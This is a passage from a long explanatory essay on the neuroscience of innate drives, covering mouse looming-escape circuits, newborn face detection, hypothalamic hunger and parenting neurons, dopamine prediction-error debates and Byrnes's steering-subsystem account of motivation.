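Evolution can adjust that threshold. In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) showed the same looming disc to two closely related deer mouse species. *Peromyscus maniculatus*, which lives in dense vegetation, mostly fled, while *P. polionotus* tended to freeze. Activating neurons in the periaqueductal gray made *P. maniculatus*, but not *P. polionotus*, speed up. When they suppressed those neurons during a looming disc, *P. maniculatus* started to run as late as *P. polionotus* does. They conclude that the difference arises downstream of the sensory neurons, so evolution apparently changed the reaction without changing how the eye detects the threat.

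In mice, this reaction seems to be largely independent of the cortex. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014), in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses*, found that the visual cortex affects how strongly collicular neurons respond to looming shapes but not which shapes they respond to. The cortex can still trigger some defensive reactions through the colliculus. For example, mice stop moving when a light flashes, and the review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes experiments in which silencing certain cells in the visual cortex made them stop much less often.

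The reaction may still depend partly on experience. Yilmaz and Meister's mice had never seen a hawk, but they were 8 to 12 weeks old and had seen many other things. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested younger mice. At 16 days, shortly after their eyes opened, 11 of 12 mice never escaped, though some froze or suddenly sped up. Mice escaped on 18% of trials at 21 days and on 66% at 28 days. The researchers then kept other mice in a box from day 21 to day 28, either in complete darkness or with normal lighting.

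| Reaction to the looming disc at 28 days | Lit box | Dark box |
|---|---|---|
| Ran to the shelter | 54% | 22% |
| Froze | 7.5% | 30% |
| Ran, but not to the shelter | 13% | 21% |

The three rows add up to about 75% for the lit box and 73% for the dark one, so a week of darkness changed how the mice responded to the threat but had little effect on whether they noticed it. This fits an innate detector with an adjustable choice of reaction. An innate response can therefore change with experience, and even ordinary cage conditions may affect it. Yilmaz and Meister's laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study, and the Harvard mice fled every time, while some of the Caltech mice froze.

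### What newborns look at

The looming detector makes a mouse run, but another innate detector may mainly serve to select what the cortex learns from. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that human babies are born with a crude mechanism below the cortex that turns their eyes towards anything arranged like a face. In their account, the cortex then learns about real faces from what the baby looks at. They called the innate mechanism Conspec and the learned one Conlern.

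Their evidence came from babies in about the first hour of life. An experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped board across each baby's view, and the babies' eyes followed it further when it showed a simple drawing of a face than when it showed the same features scrambled. This tracking fades in the second month, which Johnson took as a sign that the cortex was starting to take over.

Later tests suggest that the innate mechanism contains little information about faces. Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and their colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the top half, even when the patterns don't look like faces. Teresa Farroni and others found that newborns prefer face-like patterns only when the features are dark on a light background. A rule like "look at dark blobs in the upper half of a pale shape" may be enough, because most things in a baby's surroundings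 that fit it are faces, and the cortex can learn the rest. If Arcaro and Livingstone are right that face patches form because monkeys keep looking straight at faces, this crude reflex could greatly affect how the cortex develops.

Studies of adult monkeys provide some evidence for such a detector in the colliculus. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded 605 neurons there, of which 216 responded to pictures. The fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, showed two macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the categories for contrast, size and fine detail, so a preference for faces could not simply be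 a preference for high contrast. Within 60 milliseconds, about half of the 222 neurons they recorded distinguished between categories, and almost all of those preferred faces. A computer given the neurons' activity at that moment could tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy. Face-selective areas in the cortex take 80 to 100 milliseconds to respond selectively.

Yu and colleagues then temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The collicular neurons almost entirely stopped responding to pictures of any kind. If the colliculus detected faces directly from the retina, silencing the geniculate should have made little difference. The geniculate has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so the signals must have come through the visual cortex.

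This is a problem for the claim that the brainstem has its own senses, at least in adult monkeys, and it weakens the argument that the genome can't use cortical cells as detectors. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of the first stage of the visual cortex from edge filters, and it distinguished faces from other things about as well as the collicular neurons did in their early response. Edge cells in the real cortex form an orderly map, so the genome might be able to connect them to the colliculus by position, without any information about what each cell will represent. This might work for detecting something as crude as blobs on an oval, though it would not work for a hawk or a particular person.

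Newborns may use a different route. The neuroscientist Vlad Ayzenberg said in The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* that the same experiment in newborn monkeys would have settled how face detection develops. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of human babies one to four days old. Upright face-like patterns produced stronger responses than upside-down ones, and the responses seemed to come from the cortex. This doesn't settle the question either, because the cortex may have had its own preference or may have been receiving the result from subcortical areas. Richard Krauzlis, who led the monkey work, leans towards Morton and Johnson's idea. He suggested in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face-detecting brain circuit* that the early preference drives the development of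 face recognition in the cortex.

### Hunger, parenting and company

The hypothalamus is where experimenters have come closest to switching single drives on and off. They often use optogenetics, in which they give one type of neuron a light-sensitive protein and then activate or silence those neurons with light from an optical fibre.

One small group, the AgRP neurons, becomes more active when a mouse is short of energy. In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson activated these neurons in well-fed mice, which began eating voraciously within minutes, without training. Sternson's laboratory later found that mice came to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were active. The neurons therefore drive feeding and also make hunger unpleasant, and the rest of the brain can learn from that unpleasantness.

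Killing the AgRP neurons in adult mice makes the animals stop eating and starve. However, when Serge Luquet and colleagues killed these neurons in newborn mice in 2005, the animals grew up eating almost normally. The young brain evidently has other ways to keep an animal fed, so the drive to eat can't be attributed to that cell type alone.

The hypothalamus also helps control parenting. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported in 2014 that activating a group of neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, stopped these males from attacking and made them groom the pups instead. Mice of both sexes that had lost these neurons were much worse at caring for pups. Male mice therefore seem to have circuits for parenting before they have ever cared for a pup, along with other circuits that normally lead them to attack.

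The same laboratory has studied the need for company, and Asterisk cites this work as support for Byrnes. After a few days alone, a mouse seeks out other mice more than usual, much as a hungry mouse eats more. Ding Liu, Dulac and their colleagues found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area, one active while a mouse was isolated and the other active when it rejoined its companions. Activating the isolation neurons increased social contact, and mice avoided places where those neurons were activated. Silencing the same neurons reduced the extra social contact after isolation.

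The mouse hypothalamus has no concept of a companion, but it can detect that one is missing, largely through the lack of touch. Mice that could see, hear and smell others through a perforated barrier, but could not touch them, still behaved like isolated mice. The innate circuit can therefore rely on a rough physical sign of company. People can feel lonely in a crowd or comforted by a letter, so in humans the need for company must also depend on what the cortex has learned.

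Chen and Macosko list rodent experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups produced thirst, itch, nausea or a feeling of breathlessness. Doctors have also produced emotions in people by accident. In 1999, a French team described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became deeply sad within seconds when they stimulated a spot in her midbrain, and recovered within 90 seconds after they stopped. Such cases do not show that the steering subsystem produces the whole emotion by itself, because current can spread to fibres that run elsewhere and the woman's cortex was working throughout.

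### What cell atlases can and cannot show

If the steering subsystem consists of separate rules for separate problems, it should need more kinds of parts than a region that runs one algorithm everywhere. Researchers can now check this with large cell atlases. To make one, they measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells from a mouse brain, then group cells with similar activity into types. One atlas published in 2023 by Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted about four million cells into 5,322 groups.

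The atlases show the greatest variety of neurons in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contain far more neurons, but these are mostly the same types repeated, with modest local differences. Many neuroscientists had expected most of the variety to be in the cortex. Chen and Macosko recall an estimate that the cortex alone might have 1,000 cell types.

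Chen and Macosko describe the contrast as two scaling laws, in which the number of cell types depends on the number of neurons raised to some power:

cell types = constant × (neurons)ᵃ

Chen and Macosko find that *a* is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. If *a* were 0.5, for example, a region with 100 times as many neurons as another would have 10 times as many types. If *a* were 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many. They conclude that learning regions grow by copying the same circuit, while steering regions grow by adding new types for new problems. Growth by copying can also evolve quickly. The human cortex has become twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, which they attribute mostly to progenitor cells dividing more and producing more copies of the same circuit.

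The atlases fit Byrnes's division very well, and their data were not collected to test it. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is less independent, since they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing.

But a count of cell types is only indirect evidence about what a region does. The retina repeats the same few dozen types of neuron across the whole eye and performs fixed computations it did not have to learn. We should therefore expect repetition wherever a brain has to do the same job at many points on a map, whether or not it learns from scratch. Cell types also don't reveal synapse strengths, so the atlases, like the cortex's uniform structure, can't rule out evolutionary pretraining.

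The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide them. Yao and colleagues found more types in the lower part of the brain than in the upper part, but the lower types resemble one another more closely. Chen and Macosko call the steering types "highly discrete", which sounds stronger than what Yao and colleagues found. Comparing regions within one mouse also shows only how cell types are distributed now, not how each region grew over evolutionary time. I would put more weight on the experiments with AgRP and preoptic neurons, because they show what particular cells do. The atlases suggest how many more such cells there may be to find.

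### Is this the triune brain again?

Dividing the brain into a part that has drives and a part that thinks may remind readers of the triune brain. MacLean, one of the researchers who worked on the hamsters, developed this theory in the 1960s, and Carl Sagan made it famous. It describes a "reptilian" core, a later "limbic" layer for emotion, and a neocortex on top for reason. Biologists have rejected it, mainly because the layers did not evolve in that order. The earliest vertebrates, which lived about half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three.

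Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong and admits that his own looks a little like it, but he rejects the idea of an old brain and a new one. In his account, both subsystems are ancient and have kept evolving. Even fruit flies have a structure that learns about smells, the mushroom body, alongside another that produces innate reactions to them, and both receive signals about smells. The biggest change has been in the subsystems' relative size. The telencephalon, which mostly consists of the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's. In some parrots it reaches 77%.

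Byrnes also rejects the contrast between base drives and noble reason. Jeff Hawkins, whose view of the brain is otherwise close to his, attributes hunger and lust to the old brain and the wish to understand the universe to the neocortex. Byrnes thinks this can't be right, because a cortex that only models the world would have no basis for preferring one future to another. In his view, curiosity and compassion also trace back to innate drives in the steering subsystem, and Chen and Macosko say the same. This removes the part of the triune brain model that biologists objected to. The claim is harder to prove for curiosity than for hunger, though, because experimenters have found neurons for hunger but no set of hypothalamic neurons for wanting to understand the universe.

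### Settings that change

The steering subsystem also changes during life, as the fight counter in the mouse hypothalamus showed. Chen and Macosko give two more examples, puberty and body fat. At puberty, changes in the hypothalamus alter both an animal's body and what it wants. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which acts on the AgRP neurons. When researchers gave leptin to mice that couldn't make it, the connections onto these neurons shifted within six hours, before the mice began to eat less. Chen and Macosko interpret such changes as Byrnes interprets the fight counter. In their view, the rule "eat when reserves are low" stays the same while the recorded level of reserves changes.

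This answer works well for leptin, where evolution has fixed both the trigger and its effect. Learned changes to the escape reaction are a harder case for it. The ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus, inhibits the escape circuit by an adjustable amount. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, when researchers suppressed its inhibitory neurons, mice fled from a faint looming disc 82% of the time, compared with 37% normally.

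Mice can also learn to stop fleeing when a looming shadow turns out to be harmless. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) found in *Overwriting an instinct* that mice need certain higher areas of the visual cortex to learn this, but no longer need them once they have learned it. The researchers report that the lasting change is in the ventral geniculate, where inhibitory neurons now suppress the escape reaction.

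By Byrnes's definition, this circuit still does not learn from scratch, because the mouse flees sensibly before it has learned anything about the shadow. The change can be described as a new threshold value, but that value comes from the cortex, which has learned from experience that the shadow is safe. So each subsystem can train the other, and a learned judgement can end up stored outside what Byrnes counts as the learning subsystem.

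## How innate rewards train the learning subsystem

In Byrnes's account, most of the training goes from the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem, in a loop that repeats with every new thought. His example is someone who is downstairs, feels cold, and goes upstairs to put on a sweater.

### From feeling cold to wearing a sweater

The loop starts with a thought in the cortex, such as "I'll go and put on my sweater". Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, including perceiving, remembering and planning. Learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, receive the thought as input and make predictions from it. One might predict warmth, while another predicts how good the thought will prove overall. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with their own sensory input, such as skin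 temperature, and output a single number, which he calls the thought's valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control the muscles, so the person goes to get the sweater. If it is low, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

The climb takes thirty seconds, and nothing pleasant happens on the way, so the steering circuits have no evidence yet that the plan is good. Byrnes thinks that in such cases they pass on the Thought Assessor's guess as the valence, and that this keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, the steering circuits detect warmth and override the guess with their own value. Any difference between the two is an error that adjusts the Thought Assessor's connections, much as the error adjusted the weights of the berry network. The high valence also makes the cortex more likely to produce the same thought on the next cold evening.

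The person keeps thinking about the sweater while climbing the stairs, so the learner can link the warmth directly to the idea of the sweater, without tracing the credit back one stair at a time.

Byrnes thinks that when people consider several plans before acting, they mostly consider them one at a time, because a thought occupies so much of the cortex that two would interfere with each other. Rats seem to do the same. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had paused at a fork in a maze, and found activity that represented first one path ahead and then the other.

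### The reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning has a standard formula for how wrong a guess was, called the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left, and s′ is the one it is in now. V(s) and V(s′) are their stored values, meaning the total reward the learner expects from each situation onwards. The reward it received in between is r. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine-tenths of the same reward now. The error δ (delta) is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then corrects the old value by a fraction of the error, the learning rate α (alpha):

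new V(s) = old V(s) + (α × δ)

Suppose a thirsty monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and nothing of value follows the juice, so V(s′) is 0. The tone's value starts at 0, so the first juice produces an error of 1 and raises the value to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. Each pairing removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the value after n pairings is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.65 after ten.

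The tone also comes to produce an error. It sounds at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects nothing just beforehand. When it sounds, there is no juice yet, but the monkey is now in a situation worth 0.65. If γ is 1, the error is 0 + 0.65 − 0 = 0.65.

| Error when | At first | After 10 pairings | After 50 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| The juice arrives | 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
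| The juice is due but does not arrive | 0 | −0.65 | −0.99 |

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dipped when it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons signal δ.

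Later experiments showed that the signal can cause learning. Once a cue fully predicts a reward, the error is near zero, so animals learn little about a second cue presented with the first, as the formula implies. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and their colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons when such a reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

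The dopamine response does not move to the cue in every animal, however. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* discusses work by Shelly Flagel and colleagues on rats that learned that a lever's appearance meant food. In the rats that approached the lever, the dopamine response moved to the lever. Other rats went straight to the food dish. They had learned the association just as well, but their dopamine response did not move in the same way.

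### The dispute over dopamine

Since 2022, neuroscientists have argued about whether dopamine signals a prediction error at all. In that year, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and their colleagues proposed that the brain learns backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain registers what came before it. This can give a very different answer from learning what follows a cue. Suppose there are ten tones an hour and one reward, which always follows a tone. A tone precedes 100% of rewards, but a reward follows only 10% of tones. An animal that has stored the first figure can calculate the second:

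chance of reward after a tone = 100% × (1 reward per hour ÷ 10 tones per hour) = 10%

In this theory, dopamine does not report an error. It marks an event as important enough to learn the causes of.

The theory implies that an animal can't forget what a tone means just by hearing it without a reward, because only rewards update the stored figure. Rewards that arrive without the tone should erase the memory. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this in mice that had learned that sugar water followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until the mice stopped licking in anticipation. When sugar followed A again, they relearned the association within a few trials. A second group had unrewarded A trials mixed with rewarded B trials. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had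 first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons during the rewards on B trials, the mice kept their memory of A.

Prediction-error theorists usually explain fast relearning by supposing that the animal assigns the old and new lessons to different hidden contexts. Jeong and colleagues found such a model that fitted both groups. But they also trained a third group, which heard A alone until the licking stopped and then, in separate sessions, had only rewarded B trials. On the hidden-context explanation, the memory of A should already have been protected when those sessions began, yet the mice relearned A slowly.

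A second challenge concerns the learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), thirsty mice learned that a short tone meant sugar water. Some mice had one minute between trials and others had ten.

| Gap between trials | Pairings before the mice learned |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
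| 300 seconds | 17 |
| 600 seconds | 9 |

Multiplying each gap by its number of pairings gives about an hour and a half in every case. The dopamine response to the tone also took about a tenth as many pairings to appear in the 600-second group as in the 60-second group. The standard formula can fit these results with a different α for each gap, but it doesn't explain why α should be proportional to the time between rewards.

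There is also evidence for the prediction-error theory. In 2025, Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and their colleagues gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings. The mice's dopamine response to the original cue shrank when the extra rewards came unannounced, but not when they had their own cue. The backward theory did not predict this difference, but a prediction-error model did once the researchers gave it a realistic description of the waiting time between trials. Both 2026 studies come from Namboodiri's laboratory, so it would help to see other laboratories repeat them, especially the third group's slow relearning.

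Byrnes's account does not depend on which theory of dopamine is correct. He says that dopamine could carry the error, the correct answer or something closely related. In all of these theories, an innate response to an outcome determines what the animal learns from it. But the dispute matters for predicting what an animal will learn. If the amount learned per reward were fixed, an animal would learn most from the rewards it received most often. If Burke and colleagues are right, it learns as much from six rewards spread over an hour as from fifty.

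### Many predictors, each with its own signal

A single error signal can teach an animal how good a situation is, but not when to salivate or raise its heart rate. Byrnes therefore proposes a large set of Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds, that each learn to predict one steering signal, such as the signal for goosebumps, the stress hormone cortisol, or freezing in fear. The genome fixes the list of signals, so in his example everyone is born with a predictor for goosebumps but not one for debt. Experience determines what predicts each signal.

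The steering circuits can train these predictors because a circuit only has to identify the correct output afterwards. If food is in the mouth and the gut has too few digestive enzymes, the predictor should have triggered their release earlier. An innate circuit can detect this error without using learned concepts such as restaurants. The error signal then strengthens the predictor's connections from the cortical neurons that were active just before the meal. After enough meals, the predictor triggers enzyme release before eating begins.

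As with the sweater, the predictor's guess takes effect unless a steering circuit overrides it. Byrnes illustrates this with a story the psychiatrist David Burns tells about his schooldays. Burns was afraid of heights and wanted to join a stage crew, so a teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared and did not come back. Byrnes suggests that the learned predictor kept producing fear until an innate circuit overrode it because nothing was happening, and that this override was the error that retrained the predictor. Byrnes believes this explanation but calls it speculation piled on speculation.

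Byrnes's predictors also differ from the textbook formula, in which V is the expected sum of future rewards. Suppose a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 per second. Under that formula, a toe that hurts for 40 seconds is twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. Byrnes doesn't think people remember pain that way, and he can't tell the two apart five minutes later. He thinks the brain's value estimate is closer to a prediction of the *next* override, which would be −1 in both cases.

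The anatomy is uncertain. Byrnes places the valence predictor in a large part of the striatum, and the more specific predictors in small patches of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the nucleus accumbens. He admits the evidence for the specific ones is not solid. Behaviour is a better test, because an animal with separate predictors should be able to do things that an animal with a single stored value cannot.

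### Rats that approached what they had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that could squirt liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, with a sound, the rats got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

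After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers came out without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as before. They had not tasted the salt water in their new state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

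A single stored value can't produce this behaviour. Suppose the salt water is worth −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is −0.99. The injection does not change that value, and no liquid arrives to correct it, so the rat should stay away. Even if salt water followed the lever and was now worth +1, the lever's value would take seven more pairings to rise above zero.

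Suppose instead that the rat stores a prediction of how much *salt* is coming, and an innate circuit multiplies it by the current need for salt:

value of the lever = predicted salt × need for salt

| | Predicted salt | Need for salt | Value of the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the injection | 0.99 | −1 | −0.99 |
| After the injection | 0.99 | +1 | +0.99 |

The prediction stays the same and only the need changes, so the lever becomes attractive at once. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) generalises this. Its simulated animal learns a value for each type of reward from a separate prediction error, then adds the values, weighted by current need. It reproduced the rats' change of behaviour, while a simulated animal with one stored value continued to avoid the lever.

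Robinson and Berridge describe the change differently. In simplified form, their equation adds a term for the state of the body to the remembered value:

pull of the lever = remembered value + log κ

Normally κ (kappa) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever's pull stays at −1. If salt shortage raises κ to about 7.4, the logarithm is 2 and the pull becomes +1. But if the same term applied to every lever, the third lever's pull would rise from 0 to 2, yet the rats ignored that lever. The term must therefore apply only to salt cues, which means the rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt, not only that it was bad. Robinson and Berridge agree that the effect requires a memory of the salty taste.

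Dopamine activity shows the same reversal. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste normally pushes the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but in salt-deprived rats it produced peaks even higher than those seen for sugar. Need can also change the response to a cue. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release soon after rats had eaten their fill, before the cue had been paired with the now-unwanted food again.

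In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains the rats' behaviour with a Thought Assessor that predicts salt and an innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem that treats expected salt as good when the body is short of it. The experiment is strong evidence for such a rule but weaker evidence about its location, because an innate circuit in the cortex could produce the same behaviour. Byrnes places the rule below the cortex, as he does the hawk detector, because the rule needs an input whose meaning the genome can fix in advance, which a salt predictor provides.

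Another well-known experiment seems to point the other way. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the sugar water unless they had previously drunk it while thirsty. They apparently had to learn that sugar water quenches thirst.

Byrnes thinks the difference is mainly due to timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt came immediately afterwards, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He suggests that specific predictions, such as "salt is coming", fade within seconds or when something intervenes, but the general guess that a plan is good can last through many steps. In one of Balleine's studies, rats that had learned the task while hungry kept pressing the lever when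 full but often did not open the flap to get the food. The smell of food at the flap might explain that, but a follow-up in 1995 also found that the action closer to the food adjusted more readily to the animal's needs.

This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the results were known. Robinson and Berridge suggest instead that animals can revalue a distinctive cue at once, but not an action chosen for its remembered results. One could test the two explanations by adding a delay and a distraction between the salt lever and the salt. Byrnes's account implies that the sudden attraction should then mostly disappear.

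### More than one kind of teaching signal

If the brain makes separate predictions for separate needs, it should also have separate signals to train them. The clearest case is the fruit fly. According to Asterisk, the fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to its own compartments of the mushroom body. Different kinds respond to sugar, water, courtship and punishment. Millidge and colleagues regard this as an almost exact match for the simplest version of their model. Flies have no cortex, so an animal evidently doesn't need cortical planning to adjust its behaviour to its needs.

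Dopamine signals for different rewards are less neatly separated in mammals. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw pictures that signalled different amounts of juice or banana. In seven of them, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. One neuron became less active than usual when the monkey saw the picture for the largest portion of banana, the monkey's second-favourite of the five rewards. Most neurons responded to some mixture of the two types. The team showed that a network can still learn separate values from such mixtures. But the sample is small, and the researchers call their result preliminary.

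Need may affect learning as well as choice. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues cite, animals that were trained on a food cue while full later showed dopamine responses to the food but not to the cue, as if they had never learned the task. The team accounts for this by multiplying each prediction error by the animal's current need. That makes the salt experiment harder to explain, because the rats learned what the lever meant when they had no need for salt.

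In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain has many innate cost functions, which change as the animal develops, and that evolution supplied an architecture suited to each problem. Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay explains why a single reward for surviving and reproducing would not be enough. It would come too late, since an animal cannot learn from its own death. Evolution therefore had to supply intermediate rewards, for play and exploration as well as for food and warmth. Marblestone suggests that beavers might have one for picking up sticks.

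Byrnes mostly agrees, and thinks that different areas of the cortex also have somewhat different training signals. But he holds that the cortex learns its world-model mainly by predicting upcoming sensory input. That kind of training doesn't need a separate reward for each subject, and it leaves the steering circuits to determine what the animal wants.

### Do all motives start in the steering subsystem?

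Byrnes claims that every human desire traces back to innate drives, which is a much stronger claim than that hunger and pain train the learner. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives three main arguments for the stronger claim.

The first is that a planner without rewards never acquires aims. If every reward is zero and every value starts at zero, the prediction error is always

δ = 0 + (γ × 0) − 0 = 0

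so no value ever changes. The planner may learn to foresee the results of its actions perfectly, but every plan scores zero and it has no basis for preferring any of them. This is why MuZero would play at random forever. The argument is sound as far as it goes. It shows that a planner needs some source of reward, but not whether that source is a long list of drives or a single one, or which part of the brain contains it.

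Byrnes's second argument is that the rodent hypothalamus has cell groups for parenting and seeking company as well as for aggression, and he expects the same in humans. This makes it plausible that kindness has the same sort of origin as hunger, though a person campaigning for strangers is behaving very differently from a mouse grooming a pup.

The third comes from David Hume, who noticed that writers move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A cortex that only predicts its inputs learns what is the case, and Byrnes concludes that it needs something else to make one outcome better than another. He admits that not everyone accepts Hume's principle. The principle is also about what follows logically from what, while the question of where a motive comes from is about cause and effect. Evolution could in principle have built a preference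 into the cortex itself without breaking any rule of logic.

Byrnes makes the point more persuasively with the example of a prisoner on hunger strike for freedom. In his view, two sets of innate drives pull the prisoner in opposite directions, whereas people tend to say that the hunger is an urge and the love of freedom comes from reason. He asks why the prisoner cares about freedom and not about, say, the distance between pebbles on the pavement. If freedom matters because it leads to something else, the same question arises about that. Eventually, something has to feel good or bad without a further reason, and he thinks only an innate drive can supply that. He concedes that it is much less obvious which drive could make someone care that much about freedom.

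### Motives from prediction, novelty or influence

Supporters of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference say that the brain needs no separate reward. In their view, the brain tries to make its predictions match its inputs, either by changing the predictions or by acting on the world. A hungry animal eats because it "expects" to be well fed. One objection is that a creature that wanted only to avoid surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room. Friston and his colleagues answer that animals do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so staying there and starving would surprise them.

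This answer reintroduces innate drives under another name. Suppose an animal has an inborn expectation of being fed with probability 0.9 and starving with probability 0.1. In the theory, an outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.1 for being fed and −2.3 for starving. The animal will therefore act as if being fed earned it 2.2 more reward than starving. The expectation also has to stay fixed regardless of experience. Otherwise, during a famine, the animal would come to expect starvation and stop looking for food. So the expectation has to be stored in something that does not learn from scratch, which is what Byrnes says about drives. He adds that using one word for both expecting and wanting is confusing, because people often do one without the other.

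Other researchers propose a single drive that is much more general than hunger. One candidate is novelty, or curiosity, which rewards a learner for finding things it can't yet predict. Another is empowerment, which rewards it for being able to influence what happens next. In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the learner can reach. If a robot in the middle of a room can stay put or step in any of four directions, it has five options, or log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three options (1.6 bits), and locked in a cupboard it has one (0 bits). A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore try to leave the cupboard, and in a human world it would probably also seek keys, money and allies.

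In 2022, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued that empowerment explains much of what people value, including knowledge, status, curiosity and fun. If so, these values would require very little innate machinery. He made exceptions for sexual attraction, love and altruism, because creatures that sought only empowerment would never mate.

Those exceptions are large, and the salt experiment suggests that there are others. The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it while short of salt. A specific innate rule explains this, but a general drive for empowerment does not. Such a drive could in principle send a rat to the lever, since a rat that stays short of salt will eventually die and so lose all its options. But these rats had never been short of salt before and could not have learned that salt would help. Curiosity does not explain their behavior either, because the lever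 was already familiar.

General drives could still exist alongside specific ones, and Byrnes counts curiosity among the innate drives. There is some evidence for this in mice. In 2021, Mehran Ahmadlou, Alexander Heimel and their colleagues found that activating certain neurons in the zona incerta, a region next to the hypothalamus, made mice spend more time investigating new objects and new animals. The circuit receives signals from the cortex, which may be how it detects that something is new.

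The number of drives affects how similar learners' motives will be. If one general drive produced nearly all motives, any capable learner with that drive should come to want much the same things, and we could predict much about its aims from its design. But if motives depend on a list of specific drives, two learners with the same architecture and different lists could want very different things. For example, a learner without a drive to care about others might understand them well but never come to care about them.

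## How innate drives come to concern learned concepts

The genome could give the salt-starved rats a rule about salt because salt has a taste, and taste signals reach the brainstem along the same nerves in every rat. People also care about things that have no taste, smell or shape. They care what their friends think of them, hope their children will do well, and mostly fear death. If the cortex learns from scratch, each person builds the concepts of friendship and death during life, so the genome could not have specified in advance which neurons would represent them.

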